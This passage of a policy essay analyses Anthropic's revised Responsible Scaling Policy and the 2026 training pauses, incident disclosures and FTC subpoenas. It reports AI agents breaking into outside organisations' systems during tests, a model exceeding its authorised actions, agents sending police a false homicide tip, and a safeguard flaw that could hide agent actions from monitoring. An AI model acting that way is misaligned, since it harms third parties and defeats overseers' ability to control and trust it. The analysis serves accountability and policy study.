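The policy did influence what Anthropic built. When it released version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) credited the earlier policy with pushing it to develop better filters. Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, but that same month it narrowed the rule so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that such thefts would hardly affect the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to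 meet just as it took effect. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

Version 3.0 replaced the general pledge with narrower ones. The table compares the earlier policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

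| Situation | Earlier policy | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help people with basic training to make biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| Anthropic lacks the safeguards for a much more capable model | Delay, unless the exception applies | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards |
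| Government hackers might steal a model's weights | Stronger security required at a later level | Stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| Telling the public about risks | Separate reports on abilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The promises to delay apply only at a very high threshold. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI would have to be dramatically speeding up its own progress. Even then, if Anthropic is ahead, it may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It has added that it may also pause in other circumstances, but only at its own discretion.

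Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove they could help an amateur in a laboratory, and by the time longer laboratory trials ended, more powerful models were available. The US government had become less interested in safety rules, so Anthropic couldn't count on it to hold rivals to the same standard. And some safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report that Anthropic cites says security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible".

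The main argument, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Suppose Anthropic's models add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 0.8. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 1% to 0.8%. Pausing would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from rivals by more than 0.2 points, for instance because Anthropic's safety research would no longer influence them. Anthropic doesn't estimate this effect and acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

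Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They think it is better to admit that a company won't keep a promise than to leave the promise in place. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to decide that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

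The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely see the revised policy as a broken promise, and that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

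Anthropic did not formally break its rule, because its board could change the policy. But a pledge gives outsiders little protection if the company can withdraw it when it expects to have to honour it. California's 2025 transparency act may also have contributed to the change. It took effect weeks before version 3.0 and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which made a strict promise riskier. Anthropic doesn't mention this as a reason, and it keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so the timing may be a coincidence.

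### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, companies that had weakened their pause pledges did pause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a security test. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI paused again after a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet on 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until three weeks later. The second pause therefore lasted less than two weeks, which is still a significant delay in an industry where, according to a former leader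 on OpenAI's safety team, the time between model generations is "measured in weeks".

At the end of September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

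### Who found the incidents

| Incident | Who brought it to light | How long the public waited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July | Three days to learn of the attack, and at least a week to learn who was behind it |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic | About three months or more for the earliest |
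| OpenAI's research model gets internet access, 20 September | OpenAI | About five days |
| Anthropic's agents send Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide | Anthropic, in October | Unclear |

The companies found or disclosed most of these incidents themselves, but Hugging Face was the first to report the attack it suffered. Anthropic's disclosure in July came ten days after OpenAI traced that attack to its own agents, so the publicity may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems or to announce them.

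No private body is known to have punished either company, and developers don't set fines for themselves in their own policies. The pauses were expensive, but the companies decided when to start and end them.

Public authorities reacted more forcefully. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers marketing materials as well as security incidents, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency reportedly wants testimony from top executives. A subpoena demands information and is not a penalty, but the companies cannot simply withdraw from it as they could from a voluntary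 code.

The White House also treated disclosure as a duty. After Anthropic reported the false tip to the police, the administration said notification was "not optional", according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Yet the White House Accord, which both companies had just signed, doesn't require incident reporting.

### Why did the companies act?

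A company might pause because its own rule requires it, or because it wants to protect its reputation, keep its customers, avoid a new law or satisfy investigators. If the rule is the cause, the company should pause as soon as its tests reveal a danger, even if nobody outside the company knows about it.

| Decision | The company's own rule | Other likely causes | What the evidence can distinguish |
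|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Required them | Reputation, because it had promised them in public | The rule probably mattered, since no American law required the safeguards |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Allowed the change | Competition, politics and perhaps California's law | The pledge gave way before a pause became necessary |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Lets leaders overrule safety advisers | Bad publicity, worried customers and fear of new laws | Very little, because the causes coincided |
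| Anthropic halts some tests and training, August 2026 | Left it free to pause | The same as for OpenAI | Very little |
| OpenAI pauses again, September 2026 | Lets leaders overrule safety advisers | The same, plus the FTC's investigation | OpenAI acted on something it had found itself, but authorities were already watching |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Lets leaders overrule safety advisers | Customers, reputation and the investigation | The tests influenced the decision, but OpenAI's reason for acting on them is unclear |

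The shelved release is the best evidence that internal tests can stop a product, because the public had not yet used the model. But customers also don't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions. A bank that asks an agent to check one account would be alarmed if the agent opened a thousand. The company could therefore have shelved the model for commercial reasons, even if it had no concern for outsiders.

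In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson gave developers another reason for caution when he suggested that those who instruct agents in security tests should be liable for any harm if the tests lead to break-ins. If developers expected this to become law, a pause could save them money. Nothing public shows how much his remark influenced OpenAI or Anthropic.

To separate these causes, an outsider would need records from before the publicity began, such as test results, the safety team's advice and the managers' reasons for following or rejecting it. The FTC might obtain some of these documents through its subpoenas, and embedded evaluators might see others.

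Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon is a clearer case of a company keeping a private rule when doing so was expensive. Neither customer demand nor the law explains the refusal, and Anthropic could hardly have counted on it to win favor with other customers. However, the rule only restricted how one customer could use a model, and did not require Anthropic to stop developing more capable models while its rivals continued.

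Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the FTC, is right that the 2023 commitments had clearer guidelines for tests and public reports than the White House Accord does. The newer promises will therefore be even harder to score. She also told the Associated Press that self-regulation has consistently "failed to work", which is too sweeping given the ASL-3 safeguards and the shelved release.

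### What outsiders never hear about

The known cases are a biased sample. Outsiders usually learn that a safeguard worked inside a company only if the company discloses it, but the victim may go public if a safeguard fails and an agent breaks into someone else's computers.

Suppose a developer has 50 incidents in a year, and its agents reach outsiders' systems in ten of them. The developer publishes five of the 40 that stayed within its own systems, and victims reveal eight of the other ten. The public then hears of 13 incidents, of which eight (62%) affected outsiders, although the true share is 20%. The developer looks worse at containing its agents than it is, but the public also never hears of the other 37 incidents.

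OpenAI's own review suggests that the number of missing cases can be large. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, far more than the few incidents that had made the news. It deserves some credit for looking and for telling them, but it also decided what counted as unauthorised, which makes the count hard to check. Its repairs are hard to check too. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, but the two evaluators had not verified the fixes.
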